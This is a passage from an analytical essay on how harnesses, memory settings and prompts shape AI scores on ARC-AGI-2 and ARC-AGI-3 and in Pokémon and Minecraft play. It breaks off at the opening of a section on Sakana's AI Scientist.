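The distinction between contest systems and general reasoning models became less clear in 2026, because entrants could use strong open models. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private set, up from NVARC's 24.03% a year earlier. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the grand prize threshold of 85%. Another entrant trained a model with only 76 million parameters from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, well above the winning score of 2025.

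ARC Prize's rules made live human help impossible because entrants submitted code that ran without internet access. Entrants also had to publish their code before they got their official private scores. The code had four graphics processors and 12 hours for 240 puzzles, an average of three minutes per puzzle, so much of the work went into running a large model quickly on limited hardware.

Nguyen and Trinh's tests on this hardware help separate that work from knowledge of the puzzles. They raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 26.81% to 44.03%, and most of the improvement came from changing how the model used its time. The system gave every test grid one long attempt before giving any a second, and it limited how long the model could reason. After each answer, the model also wrote a Python program, which the system checked on the examples. The final score is close to the 42.4% that ARC Prize measured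 for the unmodified model with no time limit. So these changes, along with training on 1,036 of the model's own correct solutions, mostly let it do within the time limit what it could already do without one.

One of the top entries combined this kind of engineering with more puzzle-solving components. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. The system runs an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in Codex, OpenAI's general software for coding agents.

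| Part of Frieder's system | Purpose | Useful beyond ARC? |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents write and test programs separately | Find a puzzle's rule | Yes, for tasks with worked examples |
| A refiner inspects and revises their answers | Correct mistakes | Yes, for many tasks |
| Removing parts of the model and storing weights in three bits | Fit the model into memory | Yes |
| Keeping past work in memory between steps | Avoid repeated computing | Yes, for most agents |
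| A small model that drafts text ahead of the large one | Write faster | Yes, but trained on this system's own runs |
| Weights from reinforcement learning, in one chosen entry | Make the agents better | Probably less than the rest |

Only the first two rows are about how to solve a puzzle, and neither contains a rule, a list of likely rules or a trick with colors. Most of the other parts make the model smaller or faster. Frieder concludes that no single part explains the score, but doesn't divide the credit among them.

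Nguyen and Trinh got 56.67% from the same open model on the same hardware. They too removed parts of the model to save memory and gave it a tool for checking programs. The two systems' scores differ by 30 points, so neither should be read as a property of the model. But the gap doesn't measure the value of Frieder's agents, because the systems also differed in training and speed.

Chen's 91.25% is strong evidence that a system can find rules its designer has never seen. It is weaker evidence that a system can solve unfamiliar kinds of problem, since the format had been public since 2019 and entrants had more than a thousand public puzzles to practice on. Chollet has treated failure on the easier ARC-AGI-1 as more informative than success. In a comment that Willison quotes, he calls it the most basic test of its kind and says that failing it indicates "a near-total inability to adapt."

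A second pipeline by Frieder, built on the same model and Codex software, scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Frieder changed the instructions and the way the agents keep notes, but did not train the model on the test games. This suggests that much of the system's ability isn't tied to static grids, although a person still adapted it to the new format.

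## When does a harness stop being general-purpose?

To adapt the system from static puzzles to games, Frieder had the agents test their guesses in short bursts of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. These methods would help with many tasks, but Frieder chose them for this one. In 2026 OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation disagreed publicly about the similar problem of which parts of a harness to include in a fair test of a model.

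### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game uses a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors. On each turn the player sees the grid and takes one action, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and like the static puzzles, they rely only on basic ideas about objects. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

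The Foundation tried to make every game different, so that a strategy for one would be little use in another. Its designers checked for overlap and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level, it is

(human actions ÷ model actions)²

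In an example from *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation's paper on the test, a person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 100, so the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the human number is roughly the median for those who finished the level. In official tests, ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number, so the model in the example would be stopped after 50 actions.

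Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with six levels, the sixth has six times the weight of the first, and a player who finishes only the first three can score at most 29%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can think for an hour, or try thousands of moves in a simulation it has written, without lowering its score. This favors any harness that encourages a model to work things out before it moves.

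### The launch rule

When the Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it said its official leaderboard would not use a harness. Every model got the same short prompt, which said that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. The models had no tools, but their replies were carried forward so that they could leave themselves notes. This setup is still a harness under the definitions used here, because code has to show the model the grid and carry out its moves, so the rule excluded only custom harnesses. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% under this rule.

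The Foundation wanted to prevent two kinds of overfitting. *Task-specific overfitting* means giving a system knowledge of particular games and then testing it on those games. The program that replays human moves is an example. *Domain-specific overfitting* means preparing a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training it on many imitations of them or putting strategies for them into its harness. In the cipher contest, storing last year's messages would be like task-specific overfitting, and knowing that the organizers always write messages backwards would be like domain-specific overfitting.

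The paper bases its claim that custom harnesses don't transfer on a test with researchers at Duke University. The researchers built a harness that let a model run Python code to search its own record of past moves. They had access to only three games during development, and the harness solved all three in about as many actions as people need. ARC Prize then tried it on the other public games. Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 rose from 0.0% without the harness to 97.1% with it, but its score on the game BP35 was 0.0% both with and without it.

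The Foundation concluded that success on games a designer has seen does not carry over to unseen ones. But neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the Duke team had worked with, so the 97.1% score also came from an unfamiliar game. The harness helped a great deal with one new game and not at all with another, which is a good reason to test a harness on many games but weak evidence that this one was overfitted. The results also show that Opus 4.6 could read the grids well enough to play, which the scores at launch had left in doubt.

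### OpenAI's two settings

Scores were still very low a few months later. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. The company was surprised that the score was so low, because the model had finished *Pokémon FireRed* and solved open problems in mathematics. Its engineers looked at some of the attempts and found that much of the trouble came from how the official harness handled memory.

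OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems. One was that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. Suppose the model worked out on move 12 that clicking a red block rotates it, and planned to rotate three of them to open a door. On move 13 it had access to its earlier moves and any short notes it had written, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again.

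The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation can hold only about 40 screens. In a long game the model would therefore lose the early levels, where the designers introduce the rules.

OpenAI made two changes:

1. *Retained reasoning* sends the model's earlier private reasoning back to it with each new request.
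2. *Compaction* replaces a long history with a summary instead of deleting the oldest part.

With both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Neither setting contains any facts about the games. They would work the same way if the model were fixing a program or planning a trip, and OpenAI already used both in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, on games anyone can study, and had a commercial reason to recommend its own settings. But ARC Prize later found a larger effect on held-back games.

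### Two harnesses and two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize began reporting two results for each model, one for each of the harnesses it had used on GPT-6 Astra. Its *Standard harness*, which is limited to the model's own notes, is the same for every company's models. Its *Provider Adapter harness* uses the memory features that a model's maker designed for it, which for Astra are OpenAI's two settings. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

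| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The fairest comparison is at equal effort. At the maximum effort setting, changing the harness raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000. The widely quoted 99.9% came from a lower effort setting. The small differences within the Adapter column may be chance, because ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* says that each score comes from a single run.

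With the Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off, well above its best score with the Standard harness. Extra reasoning mattered much more when the model had to keep rebuilding its understanding of the game.

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness compares all models in the same way, and that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to win under these conditions. This defense has some merit. Astra can write any notes, and deciding what to write down is a useful skill. The Foundation also can't read the private reasoning that the Adapter carries forward.

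But the Foundation's policy is to test people and machines by the same procedure, and people don't forget their thoughts after every move. In this respect, the Adapter is closer to the human testers' conditions. The Standard harness measures playing and note-taking together, so a low score could come from weakness at either.

Newer models show the same gap. Faisal reports these results from December 2026:

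| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra gained about 30 points from the Adapter and Gemini 4 Argon gained about 48, so a shared interface doesn't put every model at the same disadvantage. The two models are 20 points apart on the Standard harness but nearly equal with their makers' memory features.

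### Which part of the memory helps

OpenAI reported only the combined effect of its two settings. In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) tried to separate their effects by running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. He also varied a sentence in the Standard harness that invites the model to include in its reply anything it wants to remember.

| Old messages | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning sent back | Average score |
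|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarized | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarized | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarized (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summarizing old messages closed 86% of the gap between the two official harnesses, without sending back any private reasoning. Anyone can add a summary to a harness for any model, so most of the benefit on these games didn't depend on special features from the model's maker. One sentence about notes also seemed to add 27 points, though it contains nothing about games.

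These figures are rough because each average uses one run per game, and Lencevicius chose games where the published gap was already large. When he repeated one game with the Standard harness, the two scores were 18 and 58. For another setup, choosing the other of two runs would have raised the average from 36 to 50. ARC Prize's own runs give firmer evidence for the broader result. Across all 25 public games, the same model won nine with the Adapter and none with the Standard harness.

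A simpler experiment in the same paper helps explain why memory matters so much. Lencevicius gave a small OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, made-up tasks that required a fact it had seen much earlier. With its full history, the model succeeded in all 200 cases. When the harness dropped old messages, the model still succeeded in all 200 if it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 if it couldn't. A player of ARC-AGI-3 often needs knowledge that it can't look up again, because the screen shows where the blocks are but not what the player learned about them three levels ago.

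### What community designers supplied

Other developers built more than memory into their harnesses. The Foundation lists these harnesses on a separate community leaderboard, where all ARC-AGI-3 scores come only from the 25 public games and are usually self-reported. The entries below are grouped by the main thing their designers supplied.

| What the designers supplied | Entry | Score on public games | Cost |
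|---|---|---|---|
| A file for confirmed knowledge | TELL | 43.9% | $1,406 |
| Memory and a tool for running code | OpenClaw | 5.2% | $2,912 |
| Code tools for searching the game's history | Read-Grep-Bash Agent | 50.2% | Not given |
| A procedure for building and testing a world model | baseline1 | 99.0% | $400 |
| A world model, with a separate builder to plan from it | Tycho | 100.0% | $2,986 |
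| A rule that guesses must fit the past before the model moves | Retrodict | 99.9% | $654 |
| Six fixed roles and a shared world model | DreamTeam | 38.1% | $18,000 |
| Nine skills extracted from competition logs | A-Evolve | 12.3% | $5,300 |

We can't tell from the table which kind of help works best, because the entries used different models at different times. The three highest scores all date from July 2026, so better models may explain much of the difference. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports a more controlled comparison, in which a harness that rewrites itself scored 20.5% and another agent, Hermes, scored 8.3%, both using the same model and game interface.

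The kinds of help also differ in how general they are. A file for notes and a way to run code are useful for almost any task, but skills extracted from competition logs may be useless outside these games, even if a model wrote them.

A world model, a small program that predicts what each move will do, is harder to classify. Suppose the AI codes a tentative rule that a blue block slides until it hits a wall. It runs all its past moves through the program and finds that on move 14 the real block stopped early, so it needs a better rule. Once the program reproduces the results of all past moves, the AI can search it for a winning sequence and play that sequence in the real game.

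Scientists and engineers use much the same method, and nothing in it refers to blocks or colors. But it suits ARC-AGI-3 unusually well, because the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, a short program can usually describe the rules, and simulated moves don't count against the score. A designer who instructs a model to work this way has noticed what works in these games. The instruction would be much less useful for negotiating a contract or writing an essay.

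A strong model may not need the instruction. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a later harness from the group that built the Duke one, where it could run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find paths, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. These programs contain a lot of knowledge about one game, but Astra wrote them while playing, so they are its own work. ARC Prize still treats the score as a joint result of model and tools, because the human testers couldn't run code.

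Fixed roles also matter less than they appear to. DreamTeam's six roles cost far more than the simpler world-model entries and scored lower, though again probably with a weaker model. General tools don't guarantee a high score either. OpenClaw, a general AI assistant that the Foundation adapted to the games, scored only 5.2% with both memory and code.

It isn't clear whether public scores tend to be too high or too low. According to the Foundation's paper, the public games are easier than the held-back ones, but according to ARC Prize's current testing policy, they are harder. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol got 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the held-back ones, which fits the paper's account better. Either way, a designer can study the public games and adjust a harness until it wins them, so a public score of 100% is weaker evidence than a lower score on games the designer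 has never seen.

### Simple harnesses in the contest

The ARC-AGI-3 track of ARC Prize 2026 provided that kind of evidence. Entrants' code played games that had been held back from them. As in the ARC-AGI-2 track, the code ran offline on limited hardware.

Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize, in June, with a harness called the Duck. The harness gave a Qwen model the grid in several forms and let it write Python as it played. The team had tried giving the model special tools, but ARC Prize reports that it did worse with them and better when it improvised. Most of the gains came from better models and from letting the model see images.

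Reki, who came second, put more knowledge of the games into the code. When the system had to explore by clicking, it prioritized small shapes in rare colors that looked like buttons. It also stopped clicking on a type of object if doing so had never changed anything. The second rule would make sense on almost any unfamiliar screen, but the first depends on a guess about how ARC's designers draw their games. Both could be switched off to measure what they add, but the announcement gives no such figures.

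Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who placed third, built extra machinery to generate several possible moves and choose among them, but his best run had all of it turned off. He also found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict his score on the contest leaderboard, which is another reason to be careful with the community scores.

Lencevicius reports that all three winners of the second milestone prize built on the Duck, and also cites a competitor who added layers one at a time to a harness of this type. On held-back games, almost every layer left the score the same or lowered it, and the changes were within the normal variation between runs.

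Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the final contest in December with 72.56% and that nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. The winning score is below those of the best commercial models, but those models are much larger and didn't have to run on one graphics processor.

A system with a simple harness can still be prepared for a particular test. In one contest entry, Frieder's system switched after six hours to a version of the model with extra reinforcement learning on records of the system's own runs. If those runs were of ARC games, the extra training was domain-specific preparation, even though it didn't change the harness.

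### Chollet's line and two borderline cases

François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI-3, and his colleagues want to measure how well a system handles problems it was "not specifically designed or trained for." The Foundation's paper therefore defines a general system as one that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3 and that customers reach through a general-purpose interface. A harness is custom if someone who knows the games built or configured it for those games. Even choosing which tools to include can count as customization.

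This rule covers how a harness was developed as well as what it contains. OpenAI's two settings pass because the company had already built them for other work, so the games had no influence on how the settings worked. They pass only narrowly, because OpenAI's engineers turned them on after studying how the model failed at these games, which sounds like configuring a harness for the test.

The general-purpose interface is only a rough guide, because a company could hide ARC strategies behind it. The Foundation's policy tries to reduce this risk by verifying commercial models only from companies whose interfaces earn more than $10 million a month. The idea is that such companies have to please customers with many different needs, so building a model that is good only at ARC would be costly. But a company could still add some ARC practice to a model that is good at other things.

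Useful ideas also move from harnesses into models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, began as a technique people applied from outside the model. OpenAI later trained its o1 model to reason this way without being asked. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will also be built into models.

Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, is harder to classify than OpenAI's settings. Its developers combined the kit with PRO-LONG's searchable history and scored 99.95% on the public games. The kit is meant for ordinary business tasks, a searchable history is useful in most long jobs, and the agent itself wrote the 734 scripts it used across the 25 games, so the contents are close to those of a general-purpose harness. But the developers put these parts together for ARC-AGI-3 and borrowed a method from a team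 that had worked on the same test, so the harness is custom under the Foundation's stricter rule. It is probably best described as a general-purpose kit in a configuration chosen for one test. The developers could find out how much that choice mattered by running the same configuration on the held-back games and then on a task that isn't a game.

In the second case, humans supplied almost no strategy. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* describes a project in which GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games and wrote manuals for them. Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash then used those manuals and scored 96.42%. No person had to work out the rules, so human designers can't take credit for the solution. But Gemini was no longer playing unfamiliar games, because it had instructions from a player that had already finished them. Whether that player was a person or another model makes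 no difference to a test of Gemini.

A harness can stop being general-purpose even if no human insight goes into it. Agno's result is evidence that Gemini can follow a good manual, which is useful, but GPT-5.6 did the exploring that ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test. If the manuals also contain lessons about how to approach a new game, those lessons should raise Gemini's score on the held-back games, which GPT-5.6 has never played.

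## How much help did language models need to play Pokémon and Minecraft?

Agno's manuals passed one model's discoveries on to another. Voyager, a 2023 system, let a model save its own discoveries as small programs and reuse them. Voyager played Minecraft, a game with no fixed goal, set in a world of blocks. Players usually gather materials and craft better and better tools, first from wood, then stone, iron and diamond.

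### Voyager's tasks, skills and ready-made actions

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 without training it further. Their harness repeated five steps:

1. GPT-4 picks a task that suits the player's surroundings, belongings and past results. Wang and colleagues call this the automatic curriculum.
2. The harness searches the skill library, a store of programs that worked before, for the five most relevant ones.
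3. GPT-4 writes a program for the task, and the harness runs it in the game.
4. The harness returns any errors and messages, such as a note that the player needs seven more iron ingots. A separate request to GPT-4 then judges whether the task succeeded and suggests corrections.
5. After a success, the program goes into the library. After four failed tries, GPT-4 picks another task.

In 160 rounds, Voyager found 63 kinds of item, 3.3 times as many as other language-model agents that Voyager's team had adapted to Minecraft. It made diamond tools in one of its three runs, and the other agents never did.

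GPT-4's programs could be short because people had already written the basic actions. One function finds a given kind of block nearby, goes to it and mines it. Another walks to a crafting table, looks up the recipe and makes the item. A third attacks a creature and picks up whatever it drops. GPT-4 also got a text description of its surroundings instead of images, so it never had to recognize a tree or aim a sword. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they were not trying to solve perception or movement.

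The prompts also contain some knowledge of Minecraft. One code example includes the fact that iron ore is usually underground. At first, the harness shows GPT-4 only ten kinds of item from its inventory, in effect a list of what a beginner needs. GPT-4 chose the tasks, but people had narrowed the range. The curriculum prompt rules out building, planting and trading, because the system couldn't confirm from text that such tasks had worked. A later study, *VoyagerVision* (2025), describes this prompt as focused on collecting resources, from wood to diamond.

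Wang and colleagues tested Voyager with parts removed or replaced. It found 93% fewer kinds of item when its tasks were chosen at random instead of by GPT-4, and 73% fewer without the step that checks whether a task succeeded. Without the skill library, its progress leveled off late in the run. It found 5.7 times as many kinds of item when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did. A curriculum written in advance by people did worse than GPT-4's, partly because it couldn't adapt to what was happening in the game.

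These results are good evidence that GPT-4 did useful planning, and that its plans were better than one human-designed replacement. But none of the ablations removed the ready-made actions, so they don't show how much those actions contributed.

The library also helped in a new Minecraft world, where the player started with nothing and had four new tasks. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking about 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 but usually needed 26 rounds or more. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, failed all 12 attempts by itself and succeeded in 4 with Voyager's library.

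### Three Pokémon streams

In the early Pokémon games, the player explores a region, trains creatures to fight, wins eight badges and then faces a final series of opponents. Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempts at *Pokémon Red* in early 2025. David Hershey, who built the harness, said in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he wanted to see how Claude handled very long tasks. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, set up a similar stream for Gemini with the nearly identical *Pokémon Blue*. A third channel used OpenAI's models.

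Zhang's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), and Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describe his harness in detail. Less is public about the GPT harness, and the details of it below come from TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* and Mein-MMO's *ChatGPT has been playing Pokémon on the GameBoy for a week*. The main source for Claude's later runs is *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon*, a forum post from 2026.

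| Run | What the model saw | Tools | Harness changes during the run | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Red*, 2025 | Screenshots with an overlay, facts from game memory | Automatic walking to a chosen square on screen, notes, a critic | Hershey refined it before streaming | Three badges; about 215,000 actions by April |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue*, first run, 2025 | Screenshots with a grid, text from game memory, a text map of explored areas | Path-finding agent, boulder-puzzle agent, critic, summaries | Many | Finished in 813 hours |
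| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue*, second run, 2025 | As above | As above | None | Finished in 406.5 hours |
| GPT-5, *Red*, 2025 | Screenshots, a minimap | List of goals, self-critique | Not reported | Finished in 6,470 steps, about 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.7, *Red*, 2026 | Screenshots with walkable squares marked | Zoom, saved screenshots, notes | Not reported; new tools before the run | Finished in May 2026 |

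Action counts aren't comparable between rows, because each harness let the model send a different number of button presses at once. Even among the Claude runs, Opus 4.7 could send longer sequences than earlier versions. One viewer suspects it needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to get equally far, despite taking fewer steps.

Comparisons between models on the same stream are somewhat more reliable. GPT-5 needed 3,985 interactions to win four badges, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 needed more than 10,000.

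### What Zhang's harness did for Gemini

Gemini 2.5 Pro could not read the Game Boy's screen reliably, so Zhang's harness took information from the game's memory and turned it into text. The harness labeled each square as water, grass, a tree the player could cut down, and so on, and added squares to a map once the player had explored them. At one point Zhang stopped giving Gemini images of the screen, and Gemini played about as well as before.

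So the code handled most of the perception and some of the memory. This is the kind of help that Chalmers and his coauthors criticized in BACON, because a program had sorted the scene into useful categories before the model reasoned about it. The help still fell far short of a solution, since Gemini had to decide where to go, what to buy and how to fight, and keep its plans consistent for hundreds of hours.

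The two helper agents were copies of Gemini with special prompts. The path-finding agent worked out routes by reasoning alone, some up to 150 moves long. The second agent solved puzzles in which the player pushes boulders onto switches. Its prompt gave task-specific explanations of how boulders move and how to check a plan, but didn't include the answers. Zhang added this agent after Gemini had solved two of the four boulder puzzles in a cave called Victory Road and was making slow progress on the others. According to *Gemini 2.5*, Gemini wrote most of both prompts.

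The harness couldn't make up for a weak model. Other Gemini models made very different progress with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find even fairly simple paths.

One of Gemini's solutions is hard to credit to Zhang or to a walkthrough. On a sloping road that pushes the player south, Gemini got stuck on a square that was open only to the north. A person could escape by pressing buttons quickly, but the harness was too slow. After four hours of failed attempts, Gemini used Fly, a move that carries the player to a town already visited. No walkthrough covers this problem, because it arises only from the delays in Zhang's harness.

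### Changing the harness in the middle of a game

During the first run, Zhang watched Gemini play and changed the harness when Gemini had trouble. He says that he improved its general reasoning and gave it only one specific hint. Because of a bug in the game, he told Gemini to talk to a certain character twice to get a key.

Even a general tool can be a large hint if a developer adds it at the right moment. Julian Bradshaw notes in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* that Zhang added the path-finding agent on April 14, and that it enabled Gemini to solve a maze where it had been stuck. Zhang had also told Gemini to stay on that floor and solve the maze, but it left anyway. Zhang was helping during the run, like the person at the other end of Ned Block's two-way radio.

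Zhang didn't change the harness during the second run, so live help can't explain Gemini's success. But he had already watched Gemini play the whole game, and his tools reflected what he had learned. He also planned to improve the harness and start again if Gemini became hopelessly stuck, which made it more likely that the run people eventually heard about would be a successful one.

The second run took half as long as the first, even though it included a difficult optional dungeon that Gemini had skipped the first time. We can't attribute all of the speedup to the better harness, because Zhang had also switched to a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and told it to play as if it had never seen the game.

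Karten describes how, in later games, Zhang replaced his hand-written specialist agents with general tools, which the model used to build its own helpers.

### Why people disputed the comparison

By April 2025, Gemini had gone nearly twice as far as Claude in about a third as many actions. Logan Kilpatrick, who led Google's AI Studio product, publicized Gemini's progress and mentioned that the two models used different harnesses. Bradshaw argued that this difference made it impossible to tell which model was better.

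Claude and Gemini both had advice in their prompts, annotated screenshots, facts from the game's memory and a second copy of the model as a critic. Gemini's screenshot labels were more detailed, and it had a map of everywhere it had been, so it could plan a route halfway across a known map. Claude's walking tool was more reliable than Gemini's because ordinary code found the path, but it could only reach squares on the current screen. Claude had to work out for itself how to get around a wall to something it couldn't see. One commenter who had studied both setups considered this a serious handicap.

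Zhang agreed with Bradshaw. When someone on Reddit asked why Gemini had been so much more successful, he replied, "Better framework, in my opinion." On his page, he also asks readers not to treat the stream as a benchmark, since the models had different tools and information.

Hershey had deliberately kept Claude's harness simple. He thought it would be trivial to build a better program for beating Pokémon with Claude somewhere inside it. Programs have beaten the game without a language model. A hand-written bot finished it in under two hours in 2017, and a small neural network beat it in February 2025 after training on the game with specially designed rewards. We therefore can't learn much from a win unless we know what the designers supplied.

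Another commenter replied that nobody had claimed the streams were a rigorous test, and that it was impressive for an untrained model to get so far with fairly light help. That's a reasonable defense of Gemini's achievement, but it doesn't help us compare Gemini with Claude.

A fairer comparison would use one harness for every model. A friend of Bradshaw's tried this with Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, using Hershey's basic scaffold. The resulting post, *Research Notes*, concludes that performance depends heavily on the scaffold and tools. Bradshaw reports that without a refined harness, models from all three companies had trouble even leaving the bedroom where the game begins. His friend's early impression was that the models differed only slightly, with Gemini better at making maps and Claude quicker to abandon a hopeless plan.

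### How Claude finally beat Red

Claude's later attempts show more clearly which abilities it lacked. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, then spent months there because it didn't recognize the boulder switches. Hershey gave Opus 4.7 a tool for zooming in, probably for this reason, but the new model's vision was so much better that it saw the switches without the tool. He also let it save screenshots, which helped a little elsewhere in the game.

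By then Hershey had removed other help, including the critic, some visual hints and much of the general advice. Nobody tested older models with the new harness, so we can't separate the effects of the changes. Opus 4.7 was also lucky. Early in the game it threw away an item that teaches Dig, a move for escaping caves. Previous Claudes had often used Dig when they were confused, which reset the puzzles they had partly solved.

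### Playing from screenshots alone

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Fable 5, had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a 2004 remake of *Red*, with a "minimal, vision-only harness." According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the model used raw screenshots and had no maps, navigation aids or extra information from the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with *FireRed* even with helpful tools. In July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten *FireRed* with a vision-only harness, on the GPT Plays Pokémon stream.

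These runs are strong evidence that the 2025 harnesses made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. Nobody had to turn the screen into text or mark the walkable squares for Fable 5.

Neither company's announcement describes the rest of its harness, and "vision-only" is a loose label. The blogger Qingze Hu examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses and found that some with labels like this gave the model its coordinates from the game's memory. Just one of the nine showed the model only screenshots.

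Hu then built a stricter harness and tested Fable 5 on a Chinese translation of *FireRed*. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) reports that Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 decisions, at a cost of $65.40. This result independently supports Anthropic's claim about the early game, though it comes from a single run that stopped at 2,000 decisions.

Hu published everything, so we can see what help was left. The model received one screenshot per turn and its own notes. It could press buttons and rewrite those notes, and every 20 turns it summarized what had happened. The instructions were about 350 words long and contained no maps, routes or battle advice, but they did include lessons from earlier failures. One rule was that the model should treat its notes as guesses, because a smaller model had once written that it couldn't move in any direction and then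 treated this as true for more than 1,800 turns. The rule is good advice for almost any long task, but a person had to notice the problem before adding it.

### The walkthrough inside the model

The most important remaining help probably came from the training data. People have been writing guides to these games for decades, and the models have evidently learned from them. Zhang's critic even produced a "Walkthrough" from memory to tell Gemini what to do next.

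Hu found a clear example in Fable 5's notes. After 78 turns, the model wrote that it should collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city. The game didn't mention this item for another 141 turns, so the name can't have come from the screen. Hu had told the model not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games.

Such knowledge can also mislead a model. While playing *Blue*, Gemini spent many hours looking for tea to give a thirsty guard, which is the right solution in *FireRed* but impossible in *Blue*. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* adds that models tend to remember the plot and roughly where things are, but not how to solve individual puzzles. Guides therefore can't explain everything the models did, and Fable 5 still had to find its way from one screen to the next.

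Hu tested how Fable 5 would do without a guide by giving it a recent fan-made game in which the player joins the villains. *The Brave Wanderer* (2026) compares this run with the one on *FireRed*, which used the same model, harness and limit of 2,000 turns.

| | *FireRed* | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | About 2.5 to 3 hours | About 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
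| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |

The model made about a third as much progress in the fan-made game and seemed to hit obstacles much more often. It walked past a Pokémon Center, a building where players heal their creatures, and couldn't find it again when a character later sent it there. Still, it learned which water it could cross, and after losing to another recruit, it made a plan, trained and won the rematch.

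Hu acknowledges that this isn't a clean measure of how much guides help, because the fan-made game begins with a harder maze. The game also wasn't entirely new to Fable 5, which already had information about how Pokémon battles work and identified a building in the game as one from *FireRed*. The threefold difference is only a rough indication because it comes from one run of each game.

Hu also tried *Pokémon Sapphire*, an official game with plenty of guides, and removed some of the remaining advice from the prompt. The model again recalled the walkthrough and played faster than it had in *FireRed* (Hu, 2026, *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*). The missing advice evidently mattered less than knowledge of the game.

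OpenAI cites GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The model can't have memorized a guide to that game, although it probably knew the original *Slay the Spire* well.

Hu's next planned experiment would better test how much Fable 5 relies on remembered routes. It would keep *FireRed*'s graphics and rules but rearrange the map, so a model following a memorized walkthrough would go the wrong way.

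## How much of an automated scientist's work do humans plan and select?

The people who run an automated scientist usually choose its research question. They often also have to decide for themselves which of its results are any good, because research has no built-in record of progress like the badges in a Pokémon game, which let viewers see how far a model has got.

The Tokyo startup Sakana AI built one of the best-known systems of this kind, the AI Scientist. It starts with an idea in machine learning, writes a paper about it and then reviews the paper. The developers described the system in Nature in March 2026 (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*). A June version of the article (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*) includes the prompts and many details of what people did.

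### What the templates supplied

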